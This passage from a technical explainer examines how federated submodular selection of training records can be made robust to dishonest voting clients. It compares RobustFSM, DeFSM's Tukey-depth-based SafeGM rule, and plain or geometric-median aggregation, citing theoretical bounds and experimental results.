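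A vote takes little bandwidth, since naming 10 records out of 500 takes about 90 bits, whereas reporting every gain would take 500 numbers. But votes don't show how much a client values the records it votes for. Suppose k = 1, one client values record a at 100, and each of nine others values a different record at 1. The best choice is a, with an average value of 10. Each client has one vote, so each of the ten records gets probability 0.1, and F is only 1.09.

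Rafiey's guarantee therefore subtracts an error for differences between clients. If OPT is the best attainable average value, the final probabilities satisfy

F(x) ≥ 0.632 · OPT − kγ − k²m/(2T)

Here m is the largest average value of any single record, and γ is the largest gap between one client's expected gain for a record and the average client's, averaged over the rounds. More rounds shrink the last term but not kγ. For k = 10, keeping kγ below a tenth of OPT requires γ below 1% of OPT.

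Rafiey describes γ as relatively small in many cases, and gives the example of a coverage problem in which each client is either covered or not, so γ is at most 1. The average value in that problem is also at most 1, so the guarantee is useful there only if γ is far below 1.

If clients reported all their gains instead of votes, this error would disappear, but a dishonest client could report a false gain large enough to outweigh everyone else's reports. Voting avoids this by giving each client the same limited influence.

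Rafiey also protects privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the votes. This conflicts with most defences against dishonest clients. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) explains that detecting false contributions requires comparing individual ones, which must stay hidden to protect privacy. The defences below all need to see individual votes.

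### How clients can misreport

A dishonest client may vote at random, which mostly adds noise. It can do more damage by voting for records that the other clients consider worthless, by promoting particular records, or by leaving particular records out of an otherwise honest vote. Several dishonest clients can cast the same vote or make their votes look partly honest.

Some participants misreport out of self-interest rather than hostility. For example, a hospital might exaggerate its need for images of rare conditions. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (Dughmi, 2011) gives a randomised selection procedure in which honesty maximises each participant's expected benefit. It achieves an approximation factor of 0.632 for a class of objectives that includes coverage. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) cites a proof that,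 for submodular objectives in general, no efficient deterministic procedure with the same honesty property can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best value. Neither result helps against a client that wants to spoil the selection regardless of its own benefit.

### RobustFSM: two candidate groups

A common defence in federated learning keeps the clients whose reports are most alike, assuming that honest clients agree. This assumption can fail when clients vote on records, because honest clients with different patients vote for different records, while dishonest clients promoting the same records vote identically.

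RobustFSM, which Tran and colleagues published in November 2025, therefore considers both possibilities in each round.

1. Measure the distance between every two votes by the number of records on which they differ.
2. Build a group of two thirds of the clients whose votes are as similar as possible, and another of the same size whose votes are as different as possible. A fast greedy procedure finds both groups approximately.
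3. Average the votes within each group, and send both results to the clients.
4. Each client continues from whichever result scores higher on its own objective.

The most similar group of clients should be mostly honest if dishonest clients vote at random, while the most diverse group should be mostly honest if dishonest clients all promote the same records. The server does not need to know which attack is under way, because honest clients can tell which group's result serves them better.

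The tests used 60 clients, of which 25%, 33% or 49% were dishonest, and a pool of 500 images. The clients chose 10 images from CIFAR-10 or 9 from PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine categories. Quality is the average value of the chosen images to honest clients, scaled so that a random subset scores 0% and the result of Federated Continuous Greedy without an attack scores 100%.

The most damaging attack promoted the lowest-ranked records. With 33% of clients dishonest, it reduced the quality of Federated Continuous Greedy, which has no defense, to 40% on PathMNIST, while RobustFSM kept 85%. On CIFAR-10, Federated Continuous Greedy kept 80% and RobustFSM 96%. With 49% of clients dishonest, Federated Continuous Greedy fell to 0% on PathMNIST, no better than choosing at random. Random votes did much less harm. On CIFAR-10, Federated Continuous Greedy kept more than 90% of its quality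 even when 49% of clients voted randomly.

Both groups were necessary. Using only the most similar group gave worse results than no defence when dishonest clients promoted the same records, as did using only the most diverse group when they voted at random.

RobustFSM is a heuristic with no proven guarantee. Tran and colleagues hypothesize that one of the two groups will be mostly honest. The 33% case also suits the method particularly well, because each group leaves out as many clients as there are dishonest ones. With 29 dishonest clients, a group of 40 must include at least 9 of them and could include all 29. Tran and colleagues tested the attacks separately, but some dishonest clients could cast identical votes while others cast random ones, so that each group excludes only some of them.

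### Measuring the part of a result that honest votes cannot explain

*DeFSM* (Tran, Truong and Le, 2026) takes a different approach and proves a bound. It also replaces the server, which could itself fail or cheat, with a smart contract, a blockchain program that no single party can alter. The contract makes the decisions but can do only light computation, so participants called agents do the heavier work. Some of these agents may be dishonest too.

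DeFSM first discards every vote that does not name exactly k records. A dishonest client can then choose only which k records to name. The safety deficit σ measures how much of the combined vote w cannot come from honest clients. It is the smallest share for which

w = (1 − σ)g + σp

where g is some weighted average of honest votes, and p is any set of probabilities that respects the budget. A result with a deficit of 0 is called safe. If seven honest clients vote for records a and b, and three dishonest ones vote for two records that no honest client chose, the plain average has σ = 0.3. A rule that adopts one client's whole vote has a deficit of 0 if that vote is honest, and as much as 1 if it is not.

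If every round has a deficit of at most σ, the final probabilities have an average value to honest clients of at least

(1 − e^(−(1−σ))) · OPT − 2kζ − k²m/(2T)

OPT and m now refer to the honest clients only, and m is the largest value any of them gives to one record. The number ζ is the largest gap between an honest client's expected gain for a record and the honest average. The false votes affect the bound only through σ. With σ = 0.3, the factor is 1 − e^(−0.7), or 0.503, compared with 0.632 when σ = 0, a reduction of about a fifth.

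### Where the proof needs monotone objectives and similar clients

The proof follows the one for ordinary greedy selection. Let x be the current probabilities.

1. A step in the direction of any honest vote raises F at a rate of at least OPT − F(x) − 2kζ. The voter picked the k records with the largest gains under its own objective, and the last term allows for the difference between that objective and the average. The same bound holds for every weighted average of honest votes.
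2. The unexplained share σ raises F at a rate of at least 0, because monotonicity makes every expected gain non-negative.
3. Each step therefore closes at least a share (1 − σ)/T of the remaining gap, apart from the error terms. After T steps, at most e^(−(1−σ)) of the original gap is left.

In step 2, false votes waste part of each step but never undo progress, because the objective is monotone. Suppose instead that the objective is not monotone, the remaining gap is 10, and false votes with a share of 0.3 promote a record that lowers the objective by 40. The honest votes add 7 per unit of step size and the false votes subtract 12, so the selection gets worse. An objective with redundancy penalties could behave this way. In federated learning, where reports are gradients that can point in any direction, even a small false share can push the model the wrong way. Tran and colleagues conclude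 that their bound does not carry over to that setting without new ideas.

Step 1 also needs monotonicity, for the same reason as in the proof for ordinary greedy selection.

The assumption that honest clients are similar is much more restrictive. Suppose there are ten kinds of image, each client's patients have images of only one kind, and a record is worth 1 to clients of its kind and 0 to the others. With k = 10, the best subset has one record of each kind and is worth 1 to every client. If the kinds are equally common among clients, a record's expected gain at the start of selection is 1 for clients of its kind and averages 0.1 over all clients. This makes ζ at least 0.9 and the error term at least 18, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even if every client is honest.

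As with whole sources, some limit on differences is unavoidable, because dishonest clients can look exactly like honest outliers. Even a deficit of 0 does not ensure a representative result. If nine honest clients vote for a and one votes for b, a combined vote for b alone is safe. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) proves that rules that always stay among the honest reports can still approximate the honest average poorly, with a ratio of at least 2d in d dimensions. In the DeFSM theorem, one honest vote is guaranteed to be nearly as good as another only if ζ is small.

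### Finding a safe point in two dimensions

The smart contract cannot identify the honest votes, so it cannot compute the deficit. DeFSM uses Tukey depth instead. The Tukey depth of a point in the plane is the smallest number of votes on either side of any line through it, including votes on the line.

A point whose depth exceeds the number of dishonest votes is safe. If it were not, some line through it would have every honest vote on one side. The other side would contain only dishonest votes, which are fewer than the point's depth requires.

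The same argument works for numbers on a line. Suppose five honest reports are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two dishonest ones are both 100. The median, 4, has depth 4, which is greater than the number of dishonest reports, so it must lie within the honest range. The mean, about 30.7, has a depth of only 2.

*Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoints* (2020) had already used centerpoints to keep honest participants in a network from being drawn outside the range of their starting positions. However, votes on n records are points in n dimensions, where a point deep enough to guarantee this is certain to exist only if the dishonest share is below 1/(n + 1). With 200 records, that is less than 0.5%, which does not allow for even one dishonest client among 60. In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026), Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues note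 that this limit applies to any rule that must always stay among the honest reports. They show that a looser requirement, staying within a constant multiple of the radius of the smallest ball around the honest reports, needs only an honest majority.

In two dimensions the limit is one third. SafeGM, the rule that DeFSM uses to combine votes, therefore makes its decision in a plane.

1. Discard invalid votes, and keep one copy of each distinct vote. Multiply each vote by the same random table of numbers to turn it into a point in the plane.
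2. Find the geometric median of these points. If its depth is less than a third of the number of votes, use a point of the greatest possible depth instead, which always reaches a third.
3. Find weights on the votes that add up to 1 and reproduce the chosen point, making the largest weight as small as possible. Apply the same weights to the original votes.

Step 3, called capped lifting, is needed because many combinations of votes lead to the same point in the plane, and some of them might put nearly all the weight on a few dishonest votes. Tran and colleagues prove that if the chosen point has depth D, there are always suitable weights no larger than 1/D. With q distinct dishonest votes, the deficit is therefore at most q/D. This bound holds in all n dimensions, whatever the votes contain.

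The contract fixes the random table only after the clients have committed to their votes, so a dishonest client cannot target a favourable point in the plane. The bound holds even without this precaution.

In the full system, each agent applies SafeGM to a random sample of votes, and the contract applies it again to the agents' results. The contract needs only two numbers from each agent. An agent's sample of 20 exceeds the guaranteed tolerance if it includes seven or more dishonest clients. If 10 of 60 clients are dishonest, the chance of this is 1.2%. If 20 are dishonest, the chance is 53%.

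### What the method gains over the plain mean

SafeGM has a weaker worst-case bound than plain averaging. Once invalid votes are discarded, the mean's deficit is at most the dishonest share. For SafeGM, the depth D may be as low as a third of the number of votes, so the deficit may be up to three times the dishonest share. The table compares the two for 20 distinct votes, where D is at least 7, and omits the error terms, which are the same for both.

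| Dishonest votes | Mean: largest deficit | Mean: factor | SafeGM: largest deficit | SafeGM: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.593 | 0.29 | 0.510 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.551 | 0.57 | 0.349 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.503 | 0.86 | 0.133 |

A greater depth would help, but depth cannot go much above half the number of votes unless many points coincide or line up. Even at half, SafeGM's bound would be about twice the mean's.

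The bound for the full system adds the deficits from the two stages. If 30% of clients and 30% of agents are dishonest, the sum can exceed 1 even at a depth of 10 in both stages, which makes the guarantee zero. Averaging at both stages would give a deficit of about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which still leaves a factor of 0.39.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports a similar reversal in federated learning. It proves that the mean is the best possible rule when each dishonest participant can do only limited harm and honest participants' data differ enough. Discarding invalid votes limits the harm each dishonest participant can do in much the same way.

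DeFSM performs better in experiments and needs less communication. Tran and colleagues tested it with 60 clients and 20 agents per round, who chose 10 images from a pool of 200. When 30% of each group was dishonest, replacing SafeGM with the mean only in the contract's stage raised the measured deficit from 0.30 to 0.42 and lowered quality from 0.79 to 0.68. A quality of 1 now means the result of averaging only the honest votes, and 0 still means a random subset. In the worst case, every dishonest result can have a weight of 1/D, but in the tests, results far from the others received much less.

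The following table covers five kinds of false vote. In every row, 20% or 30% of clients are dishonest, and in every row except the first, 10% or 30% of agents are also dishonest. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 result first and the PathMNIST result second. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each record before averaging the rest.

| Rule | Average quality | Worst run | Largest deficit |
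|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median at a trusted server | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.27, 0.30 |
| Geometric median run by agents | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.35, 0.39 |
| DeFSM | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.41, 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.36 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Plain mean | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.50 |

DeFSM achieved about 91% of the quality of the geometric median computed at a trusted server. An agent-run version of the median did slightly better than DeFSM, but the contract cannot compute it, so either each agent would have to download six times as much data or each client about twice as much. Under DeFSM, a client needed results from an average of 9.3 of the 20 agents, about 4 kilobytes.

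The trimmed mean shows that a low deficit is sufficient but not necessary for good quality. Its deficit was close to 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee, yet it had the best average quality of the four rules that agents ran on both datasets. It was also unreliable, because it requires an estimate of the fraction of participants who are dishonest. When that estimate was off by ten percentage points, the quality of its worst run on PathMNIST fell from 0.36 to 0.06. For the other three rules, quality fell as the deficit rose, with a rank correlation of −0.86.

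DeFSM also performed well when most clients had images of only one class, a case in which the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Its worst run with the standard sample size had a quality of 0.43. Only 4 of 240 runs fell below 0.5, compared with 4 for the geometric median and 22 for the plain mean.

This evidence depends on the attacks tested. Every dishonest agent submitted nearly the same result, made up of the lowest-ranked records. Such results tend to be far from honest ones and so to receive little weight. Dishonest agents whose results resembled honest ones might receive more weight. The same mechanism can also give little weight to an honest specialist hospital, whose votes may be just as far from everyone else's.

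### Why the geometric median failed in one study and led in another

In the RobustFSM tests, the geometric median did much worse than the plain mean when dishonest clients promoted the same records. A year later, the same researchers judged DeFSM against the geometric median.

The geometric median's breakdown point of one half matters little here, because a valid vote can never be arbitrarily far from the others. It matters more that every voter pulls on the median with equal force. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a principle of fairness. Identical votes all pull towards the same point, while honest votes that differ pull in many directions and partly cancel out.

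Suppose, as an extreme case, that 40 honest clients vote for ten records each with no overlap, and 20 dishonest clients all vote for the same ten other records. The mean gives the dishonest vote its proportional weight of 33%, while the geometric median, found by balancing the pulls of all the votes, gives it 56%. With 26 or more dishonest clients out of 60, the geometric median is exactly the dishonest vote, so this can happen even when most clients are honest.

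DeFSM's tests differed in two ways that reduce this problem. The agents removed duplicate votes before computing the geometric median, which in the example leaves one dishonest vote among 41, with a weight of 2.4%. The rounding also differed, as RobustFSM took the k records with the highest probabilities. If the votes in the example stayed the same in every round, the plain mean would give each promoted record a probability of 0.33 and each honest one 0.017, so all ten chosen records would be false. Pipage rounding would choose 3.3 false records on average.

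The two sets of experiments also used different pools and attacks, and neither separates the effect of duplicates from that of rounding. The DeFSM tests did not include RobustFSM, so they do not show which defence is better.

Dishonest clients can easily evade duplicate removal by each changing one record in a shared vote. Tran and colleagues included this attack in their DeFSM tests. Averaging votes in small random groups before combining them can also help the geometric median when clients are dissimilar. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) does this with client reports in federated learning. The averages are more alike than the individual reports, but one dishonest report can contaminate its whole group. With groups of two, 20 dishonest clients out of 60 could affect 20 of the 30 averages.

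Removing duplicates can even help the attacker when honest clients agree. If 40 similar hospitals cast five distinct votes and 20 dishonest clients each cast a slightly different one, 20 of the 25 votes left after duplicates are removed are dishonest. DeFSM's theorem requires honest clients to have similar objectives, but DeFSM's vote counting works best when every honest client votes differently.
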